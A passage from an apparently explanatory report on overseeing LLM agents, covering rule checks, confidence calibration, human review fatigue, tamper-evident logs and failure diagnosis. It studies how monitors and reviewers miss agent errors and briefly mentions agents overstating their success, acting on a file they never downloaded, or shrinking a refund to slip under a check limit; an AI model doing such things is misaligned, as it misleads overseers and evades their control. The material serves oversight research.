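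That figure probably overstates the errors. The blocked flight change on the basic-economy ticket also appears in a reference solution, but the check was right to block it because the agent had not yet upgraded the cabin. Twenty of the 63 came from a rule requiring the agent to read a record before changing it, and some of these may also have been good calls made too early. The baggage check is more clearly faulty, but an engineer can test a correction on the same 42 calls.

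Formal proofs don't solve this problem. Sankar and colleagues proved that their software applies the written rules faithfully, but they note that the proof can't detect a mistake in translating the policy into those rules. For example, if someone codes the 24-hour cancellation window as 42 hours, the software will enforce 42 hours.

Rules also go out of date. Suppose the airline extends the cancellation window from 24 to 48 hours and updates the prompt but not the code. The agent will tell a passenger at hour 30 that she can cancel, but the check will block the cancellation. She will complain, and the airline will find the mistake. If the airline instead shortens the window and forgets to update the code, the check will still allow cancellations that the new policy forbids, and the customers who benefit are unlikely to report it. After each policy change, the airline should therefore rerun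 past cases whose correct verdicts it knows, including some that the checks should block.

Hong and colleagues point out that a company can remove a rule from the prompt once code enforces it. This leaves one copy to maintain and a shorter prompt for the model to follow. But the agent will then discover the rule only when the code blocks an action, possibly after promising the customer something it can't do.

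### Do checks make agents less useful?

Evidence is mixed on the common objection that checks make agents safer but less helpful. The best evidence that checks can help comes from Reddy and colleagues, who found that four checks on the airline agent raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The checks also made the agent more consistent. It completed 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. With the newer GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the team has not repeated that test.

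A check can raise the success rate because a wrong cancellation usually ruins the task, and without a check the agent may never learn of its mistake. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed without checks, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. If a check blocks the call, the booking stays in place and the agent can try something else. The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked a call. The error messages may account for part of the gain, since the study didn't compare them with a refusal that gave no explanation.

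Results are less favourable for the retail agent, which handles orders and returns. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, its success rate fell by 7.9 percentage points even with explanations, while the airline agent's rose slightly. The retail agent's success rate also fell by 4.7 points in a small test by Reddy and colleagues, though that drop could be due to chance. The *Soteria* team tried two other rule-checking systems with four models. In seven of the eight combinations, the retail agent completed fewer tasks without a violation than it did with no checks.

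Reddy and colleagues offer a good explanation for the difference. The retail tools already enforce many of their rules, so additional checks have little left to catch, while any mistake in them still blocks good calls. In their retail test, a coding error blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. This is a reason to find out what a tool already refuses before building another check in front of it. *Soteria* itself improved retail results for all four models, which suggests that its plans helped agents recover. But the plans also raised the average cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from about $0.32 to $0.80.

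The airline benchmark also contains unusually many requests that the agent should refuse. *PolicyGuard* (2026) counts 24 such tasks among the 50. If the whole 12.4-point gain for GPT-4o mini came from those 24 tasks, the average gain on them would be about 26 points. If only 5% of an airline's customers ask for something forbidden, the overall gain would then be about 1.3 points. Checks that wrongly stopped 2% of the other requests would lower the overall score by 1.9 points, unless the agent found another way to help.

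Such an airline would complete slightly fewer requests with the checks than without them. The airline might still be right to keep them, since a wrong refusal usually does far less harm than a wrong cancellation.

### From narrow agents to general ones

Most of this evidence comes from agents with a written policy and a few dozen tools at most. Rules are much harder to write for a general-purpose agent, such as one that can browse the web and run commands on a computer. None of the 55 general-purpose benchmarks in Hong and colleagues' review includes verifiable rules for the agent as a whole.

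Some tools make actions harder to check. A call to `cancel_reservation` does one thing, and its arguments specify which booking it affects. But a shell command, an instruction typed directly to the operating system, can copy a file, erase a disk or start another program that does either. Sankar and colleagues' system blocked 2,728 shell commands because it blocks any call whose effects it can't determine. The success rate on ordinary tasks with files and the operating system fell from 22.2% to 3.0%, partly because of the read-only permissions.

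*Soteria* produced similar results on 43 longer tasks involving files, documents and commands. Its agents broke no coded rules but completed only 9.3% to 18.6% of the tasks, depending on the model. Without checks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With *Soteria* it completed 18.6%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a violation is, and in this benchmark a violation could be as minor as failing to read a file back after writing it.

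A general agent can still have rules about the few things it must never damage. A company can't list everything a coding agent might properly do, but it can list its production databases and require a person to approve their deletion through a channel the agent can't use. The company can enforce this rule without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve, and it would have applied to the PocketOS deletion. But the rule doesn't protect anything left off the list, and an agent that can run arbitrary commands may find a route to the database that the rule doesn't cover. With general agents, companies therefore usually have to rely more on permissions than on checks on individual actions.

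## When an agent's confidence can be trusted

Fixed checks can't detect that the airline's agent is cancelling a passenger's May trip when she asked for the June one. An employee would probably notice, but the airline can't afford to have staff read every proposal. Kumar and Singh's confidence layer sends staff only the cases the agent rates as doubtful. For this to work, the agent has to rate its confidence lower when it is wrong, and staff have to catch the mistakes that reach them.

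### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks and states a probability of success for each. Let pᵢ be the stated probability for task i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate, so that tasks rated 80% succeed 80% of the time. To measure it, researchers usually sort tasks into bins of similar confidence and average the gaps, which gives the expected calibration error:

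ECE = Σ (share of tasks in bin b) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Discrimination is how well the scores rank successes above failures. The usual measure is A, the quantity in Bouchard's formula for cascades:

A = P(pᵢ > pⱼ, given that yᵢ = 1 and yⱼ = 0)

Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

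Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

An agent that always reports 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. But A is 0.5, and its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to review. Any 100 tasks the airline picks by confidence will include about 30 failures.

A second agent also succeeds 70% of the time, but its stated confidence is 99% when it is going to succeed and 95% when it is going to fail. It is badly overconfident, and its Brier score of about 0.27 is worse than the first agent's. But an airline that reviewed every case rated below 97% would catch all the failures without reviewing any successes, so choosing the agent with the better Brier score would be a mistake for this purpose.

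### The escalation threshold

Calibration matters when the operator compares the score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a review costs c and always catches the error, and an error that nobody catches costs L. If the agent acts alone and its true chance of success is p, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. A review costs c whatever happens. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)L < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L

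If a review costs $5 (c) and a mistake costs $200 (L), the threshold for acting without review is 0.975. An agent that is 95% sure should still ask, because acting would cost $10 on average and a review costs $5. The threshold depends on the cost of a mistake, so a single threshold would be wrong for most actions. It falls to 0.5 for a seat change where a mistake costs only $10, and rises to 0.999 for a $5,000 refund.

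Suppose the agent reports a confidence of 0.98 but is right only 80% of the time. The rule lets it act because the expected loss at 0.98 is $4, a dollar less than the cost of a review. The actual expected loss is $40, so the airline loses $35 more per case than if it had reviewed them all, or $35,000 over a thousand cases. If the agent instead reports 0.80 but is right 98% of the time, the airline loses only $1 per case, because it spends $5 on a review to avoid an expected loss of $4.

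So an airline that uses this rule needs good calibration near the threshold, which a low average error over the whole scale doesn't guarantee. To confirm with 95% confidence that cases rated 98% fail less than 2.5% of the time, the airline needs about 120 of them in a row without a failure.

Often the number of reviewers is fixed. The airline should then rank cases by expected loss, (1 − p)L, and have staff review as many as they can, starting with the highest. If every error causes the same loss, only discrimination matters. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong and staff can review 200. If they choose at random, they will see about 20 of the errors. If they use the ranking, they will see about 35 when A is 0.64 and about 67 when A is 0.85, assuming that the scores of right and wrong cases follow bell curves of equal width.

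### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

When a passenger writes only that she is "not up to travelling", a member of staff can't tell what she means any better than the agent can, so the agent should ask her, which takes less work than a review. But if a payment system times out during a refund, she can't say whether the money went out, and the agent should look it up or hand the case to staff. A single confidence score would be low in both cases, so the agent couldn't use it to choose the right response.

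*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested a prompt that asks an agent for two ratings. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how much the request leaves open, from 0 (exactly one reading) to 1 (critical details missing), and must ask for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or more. It also rates its confidence in its chosen action.

The test used simulated shopping and household tasks. Matsnev made half of them vague, for example by removing the colour from a shopping request or changing a household task to "put a mug somewhere". When the agent asked about a vague task, it received the full version and carried on. The comparison agents could also ask for clarification but gave only one confidence score.

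Matsnev scored the agents on F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the vague tasks and rarely about the clear ones. Compared with the simplest single-score agent, the separate rating raised the average F1 across five models from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks.

The averages hide large differences between models. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked questions on 48% of the vague tasks, and 94% of its questions were justified. On shopping tasks, its reported rates are consistent with 4 questions on 38 vague tasks and 11 on 43 clear ones, so it asked more often when nothing was missing. An airline would need to test this behavior on its own requests before relying on it.

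The extra rating may also lower the agent's success rate, which averaged 28.6% over all the tests with one rating and 27.0% with two. Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was vague and little on the task, and calls this "capability dilution". The explanation is plausible, but the 1.6-point gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. The test was also easier than real use, since real customers are vague in messier ways and don't always answer.

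### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number along with its proposed action. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model. Matsnev argues that it is often the only practical way, because companies that rent a model usually can't see its internal calculations and can't afford to run it many times at each step. But the model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, and it may write "95%" mainly because people who sound competent write such things.

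A harness can also measure agreement between repeated samples, as Pishehvar and colleagues did for routing. If nine of ten proposals for the next action are to cancel the June trip, the score is 0.9. This method requires extra samples, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, an agent that misreads every infant booking in the same way would score 1.0 on all of them.

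Token probabilities require less computation, if the developer makes them available, because the model has already calculated them. The harness can average them over the proposed tool call, but the average reflects how predictable the text was, which is only loosely related to whether the action is right. A model that copies a booking number from the conversation may give each digit a probability near 100%, even if it has copied the number of the wrong booking.

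Other methods use features of the whole run. A failing agent may repeat a search, collect error messages or take far more steps than usual, and a small statistical model can learn from past runs which of these signs are associated with failure. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses token probabilities from every step, on the grounds that existing methods typically assess only the final action.

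Recalibration adjusts any of these scores to fit past outcomes. If cases rated 98% have succeeded 80% of the time, the harness treats 98% as 80%. A common version, called Platt scaling, converts a raw score s with a smooth curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Software chooses a and b to fit past cases with known results. As long as a is positive, the curve keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so recalibration can improve calibration but not discrimination. It would make the confidence scores of the agent that says 99% and 95% nearly perfect, but it wouldn't help the agent that always says 70%.

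### How well coding agents predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code across four files on average. A second copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but couldn't run any code. The researchers collected estimates at several points:

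- Before the task, the copy saw only the description and the existing code.
- During the task, it saw the work so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the task, it saw the finished change and estimated whether it was correct.
- In another version of the final estimate, the prompt told it to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
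| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| A, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| A, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| A, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every model was far too confident. Gemini succeeded 22% of the time but predicted a 77% success rate after seeing the finished work. The models were also poor at telling successes from failures, and Gemini was close to guessing. Using several models wouldn't have helped much, because before the task all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

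Estimates made before the task began were slightly better at separating successes from failures than the standard estimates made afterwards, even though the copy had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the model more confident and draws its attention away from the task's difficulty. On one task, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the copy read the code, which was wrong.

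Confidence often fell during the work, whether the run succeeded or failed. Claude's average estimate went from 58% to 37% to 17%. It fell by 46 points on successful runs and by 38 on failed ones. A harness that paused the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted successful runs at least as often as failed ones.

Prompting reviewers to look for bugs improved calibration for all three models but raised the cost of an estimate from $0.23 to $0.52. Reviewers given this prompt sometimes found the actual fault. In one case, the standard reviewer gave a one-line change that added a field to a list an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that other code would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%. For GPT, however, the prompt lowered estimates by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, so it didn't help tell them apart.

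Platt scaling cut the calibration error of GPT's standard estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But A was only 0.58, so most of the corrected estimates must lie fairly close to 35%. That makes them not much better than those of the agent that always estimates 70%, though an operator who saw only the calibration error would think the problem was solved.

The overconfidence is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison between prompts is much less certain. GPT's A of 0.62 before the task has a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.75, which overlaps almost entirely with the interval for its estimates afterwards. The tasks were also hard. If Gemini had still predicted 77% on easier tasks and succeeded on 90% of them, it would have been underconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models estimate their overall success rate better, so the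 size of the gap between predicted and actual success probably doesn't apply to current agents or to an airline's requests. An airline can measure the gap for its own agent from a few hundred cases that staff have checked.

### Confidence over a whole run

An agent can be well calibrated at every step and still give a poor estimate for the whole run. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent says 90% at each one and is right 90% of the time. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 35%, but the true share of error-free runs can be anywhere from 0 to 90%, depending on how the errors cluster.

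In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) distinguish step-level from trajectory-level calibration and measure the second on four models, with runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a simple predictor based only on the number of steps taken. Lin and colleagues also found that agents were overconfident late in runs, which was hidden when results were averaged over all steps. An operator should therefore check calibration separately for early and late steps.

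Counting steps works because failing agents tend to keep going. That tendency can also make a worthless confidence score look good. When Matsnev multiplied together GPT-5.1's confidence ratings for each step on household tasks, A was 0.91. Replacing the ratings with random numbers gave 0.92, and using the number of steps alone gave 0.96. A product of numbers below 1 shrinks as the run gets longer, so the score mostly measured length. The published formula takes a root that should cancel most of this effect, but these results fit a plain product.

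A long run is a legitimate warning sign, and counting steps costs nothing. But a step counter can't warn of an early error, such as a wrong cancellation at step three. Any new confidence method should predict errors better than a step counter before an operator pays for it.

One way to get a better score is to train the model to predict how its runs will end. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each step the model states its confidence c that the run will succeed. Once the outcome y is known, the training software gives each step a reward of 1 − (c − y)². If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

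1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The model can only affect the last term, so it gets the most reward by stating c = p. Overstating or understating its confidence lowers the reward.

On recorded runs of household tasks, text adventure games and shopping, training raised A from near chance to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, so the trained model did better only on shopping. Training did add some information beyond these two features. After Hathidara removed the part that they explained, the trained model's A was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's fell to about 0.5.

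In live household tasks, training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. It also improved A in the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10. Most of that gain came from recognizing which tasks were too hard. The agent was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The agent's confidence would therefore help an airline decide at the start which requests to send to staff, but it would help less in catching the one run in fifty where the agent mishandles a request it normally gets right.

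The experiment also shows why an operator should recheck a confidence score after every model update. Before training, a measure based on token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence did. After training, the measure's A fell to 0.40 on the games and 0.43 on shopping, which is worse than guessing. An operator who had tuned a threshold to the old model would have sent the wrong cases to review.

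### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The threshold of 0.975 assumed that a reviewer catches every error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of that assumption. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

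Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why an automatic check would replace most permission prompts. The testers had none of their own data at risk in the test environment, which probably made them less careful. Those who saw 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Still, even the early figure is far below the 100% that the formula assumes.

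*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found a higher catch rate. When its participants reviewed an agent's actions one at a time, they approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40%) and stopped the other 60% or so. The analysis was exploratory, and the actions and people differed from Anthropic's. The gap between 14% and 60% suggests that the catch rate depends heavily on the setting, so operators have to measure their own.

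If reviewers catch only a share r of errors, a review still costs c, but it now prevents an expected loss of only (1 − p)rL. The threshold becomes

p > 1 − c/(rL)

With c at $5 and L at $200, a catch rate of 60% lowers the threshold from 0.975 to about 0.96, and a catch rate of 13.6% lowers it to about 0.82. The threshold falls because reviews that catch fewer errors are less often worth their cost, and the agent is no safer at 0.82 than it was before. At p = 0.80 and the lower catch rate, the expected cost is $40 if the agent acts alone and $39.56 with a review. If refusing the request costs $15 in lost business and annoyance, the airline should refuse. Kumar and Singh's scheme includes this option, since it blocks low-confidence actions.

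### Habit and workload

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. These rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or plans may need changing more often.

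Many people stop reviewing. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a person who approves `python3 setup.py` agrees to whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and shouldn't be taken as growing trust.

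*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-term evidence about working reviewers. It tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months, all of code written by agents for public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The same projects didn't become more lenient towards code written by people.

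Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. All the agents they focused on were updated during the period, and if the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That probably means longer queues, though the data can't separate waiting from reading.

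If fatigue does reduce the catch rate, sending more cases to staff can let more errors through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 proposed actions by a coding agent, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer caught everything in the first 25 reviews, after which the catch rate fell by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. When the harness sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions.

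Turan acknowledges that the shape of this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and no one has fitted such a curve to people who review agents. In practice, a team needs to know how close it is to its limit. If an airline sends 20% of its 5,000 daily requests to staff, the 1,000 reviews take 50 hours a day at three minutes each. Four reviewers would have to spend less than three minutes on each case or let the queue grow. Raising the confidence threshold to be safer would send them even more cases.

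Several changes could make review more effective, though none has strong experimental support yet. The approval prompt can show what an action will do ("cancels the 14 May flight, refunds $420") instead of the command, and whether anyone can reverse it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting people approve actions they benefit from. People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it when necessary instead of approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This kind of supervision may work for a programmer watching one agent, but nobody at an airline watches thousands of conversations at once.

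An operator can get early warning of a problem from its ordinary records, for example if review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated cases take no longer than simple ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also recommends planting incorrect proposals among the real ones and using software to block any that reviewers approve. The share that reviewers reject is a direct estimate of r. If they reject 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, give or take 14 points. That is precise enough to rule out a catch rate like the one in Anthropic's study, but an airline would have to plant several hundred to find out whether its reviewers got worse between the morning and the afternoon.

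## What logs and traces can show after a failure

Some wrong actions will get past both the checks and the reviewers. The airline then has to find out what happened, whether the agent broke a rule and what to change. Its main evidence is whatever the harness recorded.

Logging means recording events, such as an airline's agent cancelling a booking at 14:03. A system is observable if engineers can work out from the records what state it was in, such as which bookings the model had in its context when it chose one. It is auditable if an outsider can check from the records whether the agent followed the rules, without relying on the operator's word. An explanation identifies a cause, meaning something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. Even a log of every event may not identify the cause of a wrong cancellation.

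### What a useful trace contains

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one missing log field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a policy requires the customer to approve every cancellation. If the log records cancellations but not approvals, an auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. An operator should therefore list the fields needed to check each rule.

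For the airline's agent, a useful trace would contain:

- the full text that the model received at each step, including the system prompt and tool descriptions
- the model version that the harness requested and the version that the provider reports having served
- settings such as temperature
- the model's full output
- the arguments and result of every tool call, including errors
- the verdict of every check, with the version of the rule it applied
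- every approval, with the person's identity and what the screen showed them

The trace should also record refused calls. Suppose it shows that a staff member approved a $420 refund, but not that a check had blocked a $900 refund from the same agent a minute earlier. An auditor then can't tell whether the refund was ordinary or the agent had reduced it to get past a limit.

An outsider also needs to know that nobody has altered the record. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. The second is an append-only log, which prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. The third is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. The highest level adds digital signatures that a third party can verify.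 A hash chain alone doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole log and recompute every fingerprint, so the airline would have to leave copies of recent fingerprints with somebody else.

Signing and chaining log entries adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that a system which checks every tool call and writes a signed, chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. But a signature only proves that an entry hasn't changed since the system wrote it, so it can't show whether the harness recorded the wrong amount in the first place.

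### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and many companies already use it for their websites and databases. It represents a run as a trace made up of timed steps called spans. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes its conventions for generative AI, which represent each agent run, model call and tool call as a span and record token counts and durations as metrics.

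The conventions also set the field names. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), the fields include the provider, the type of operation, the model requested, the model that responded, and the numbers of input and output tokens. The conventions now also cover workflows and MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. Their official status is still "Development", so field names may change, and operators should record which version they used.

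Shared names let an airline change its model provider or monitoring software without rewriting everything that reads its traces, but they don't guarantee that the traces contain enough to explain a failure. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists things that frameworks like OpenTelemetry don't fully capture, including retrieved passages, items in an agent's memory, the reasons for tool calls and changes to outside systems. Suppliers also have their own formats. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, for example, has separate span types for guardrail checks and handoffs between agents, and records traces by default, according to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026).

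### A wrong cancellation, step by step

When the airline's agent cancels a passenger's May trip instead of her June one, the trace might look like this:

| Step | What the trace records |
|---|---|
| 1 | The passenger asks to cancel her June trip because she is ill |
| 2 | A lookup returns booking R1, departing 05/06/2026, and booking R2, departing 06/05/2026 |
| 3 | The model writes that R2 is the June trip |
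| 4 | A second lookup confirms that the insurance on R2 covers illness |
| 5 | The confirmation screen shows "R2, 06/05/2026, refund $420", and the passenger presses yes |
| 6 | The checks on ownership, flown flights and the order of steps all allow the call |
| 7 | `cancel_reservation` succeeds for R2 |
| 8 | The passenger asks for an aisle seat on 6 May, and the seat tool returns an error because she has no flight that day |

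The airline writes the day first, so R2 was the May trip. The only error message appears at step 8, five steps after the model misread the date. An engineer who searched the log for errors would start with the seat tool, which worked correctly.

Even with the whole trace, people can disagree about which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit. The decisive error is at the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0. In this example, it is at step 3.

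*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, the paper assigns the failure to that component. If the airline relies on the confirmation screen to catch wrong bookings, the decisive step becomes step 5. Neither definition picks out step 2, although the easiest fix is probably to make the lookup in that step spell out the month. Finding the decisive step therefore doesn't always show an engineer what to fix.

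### How often a model can find the cause

Reading traces by hand is slow. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) needed 62.5 hours to annotate 170 failed runs for *AgentRx*, about 22 minutes each. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can do this instead. People first mark the decisive step in each failed run. A model then reads the trace and names a step, and the researchers count how often it is exactly the step people marked.

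Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a failure to the responsible agent and step, from 184 failures of systems in which several agents share a task. In 2025, their best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and their best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues have since tried the benchmark with Claude Opus 5 in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 220 failures and records what each agent received as well as what it produced. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,140 much longer failed runs, averaging 156 steps, and had people review every one.

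| Failed runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled agents | Claude Opus 5 with the raw log | 46.4% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled agents | Claude Opus 5 with the log reorganized as a graph | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built agents | Claude Opus 5 with the graph | 29.3% |
| TraceElephant | Outputs only | 17% |
| TraceElephant | Full trace | 30% |
| AgentRx, retail agent | Full trace and a list of broken rules | 42.7% |
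| AgentRx, cloud-incident agent | Full trace and a checklist of failure types | 82.5% |
| LongRCA Bench | Best existing method | 13.2% |
| LongRCA Bench | New method | 24.1% |

Models have become much better at finding the decisive step since 2025, but they still miss it in most of these tests. The 82.5% score is an exception because the cloud-incident runs had a median of only three steps. The same model scored 80.2% on them without AgentRx.

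AgentRx was more useful on the retail agent from *τ-bench*, whose runs had a median of 36 steps. It turns the tool definitions and the written policy into conditions, tests each step against them and gives any violations to a model as evidence. This raised accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%. None of the 39 retail failures had a malformed tool call as its root cause. In a third of them, the customer hadn't provided information the agent needed.

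The evidence can also point to the wrong cause. In one run, an agent acted as if it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't, and based its plan on the file. Much later, at step 51, a content filter blocked the agent. AgentRx's list of violations included the block, so the model diagnosing the failure attributed it to the filter. An engineer who accepted that diagnosis would have adjusted the filter without fixing the agent's original error.

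Recording inputs makes a clear difference. Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve accuracy by 76% in relative terms, from about 17% to 30%. Leaving out only the inputs lowers accuracy to 19%, while leaving out only the description of the system lowers it to 23%. An airline that logs just its agent's replies and actions therefore loses much of the benefit of logging.

Long runs appear to be the hardest to diagnose. In one LongRCA case, an agent planning a trip recorded a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. The agent later checked the plan repeatedly and corrected a different budget mistake, but it never fixed the hotel total. Half of the benchmark's runs continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive error. The full test used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so stronger models may do better.

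People find these cases difficult too. When two annotators independently read the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Experts later settled the disagreements, but some answers counted as wrong may still be reasonable readings of the trace. An accuracy of 24.1% is therefore not as poor as it looks, though an engineer would still have to verify every diagnosis.

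### Which fields a diagnosis needs

Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 faulty runs and 96 clean ones for *TelemetrySuffBench* to test which parts of a trace matter. In each faulty run, one component chooses a valid reference to the wrong record, much as the airline's agent chose the wrong booking, and the effect appears only later. Five models then read the runs with different fields hidden.

With everything visible, the models found the faulty step between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields that correspond directly to OpenTelemetry's generic ones. The models still detected nearly every failure, with almost no false alarms, but found the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time. They almost always picked the later step that changed the wrong record.

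Hiding only the content of the faulty decision also reduced accuracy to zero. The low score is partly due to the test's design, because without that content, pairs of runs with different faults look identical, and no model could reliably get both right. The OpenTelemetry result is a reason not to log only names, times and statuses, but it depends on a deliberately narrow choice of fields, and an operator can attach more.

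The high scores come from artificial faults. On real failures from TraceElephant, the same five models found the decisive step 9.6% to 24.3% of the time with the content visible, and never with it hidden. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a small program trained to rank steps, which was right on 90.86% of failures researchers had planted and 27.06% of natural ones. A company choosing a diagnostic tool should ask whether the tool's advertised accuracy was measured on planted or natural failures.

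Models also tend to name a cause when the evidence doesn't single one out. Zhu and Pu gave them detailed traces that fitted two origins equally well and told them to decline in such cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. Claude Opus 5 did so 12.5% of the time, and never when the prompt asked it to rule out the alternatives first. That instruction also helped two other models, but it made both decline more often when there was enough evidence.

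### Diagnosis afterwards and warning in time

Diagnosing a wrong cancellation can prevent the next one, but stopping one in progress requires somebody to recognize the problem before the agent acts. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these tasks by whether an auditor can see only the agent's configuration before a run, part of the trace during it, or the whole trace afterwards.

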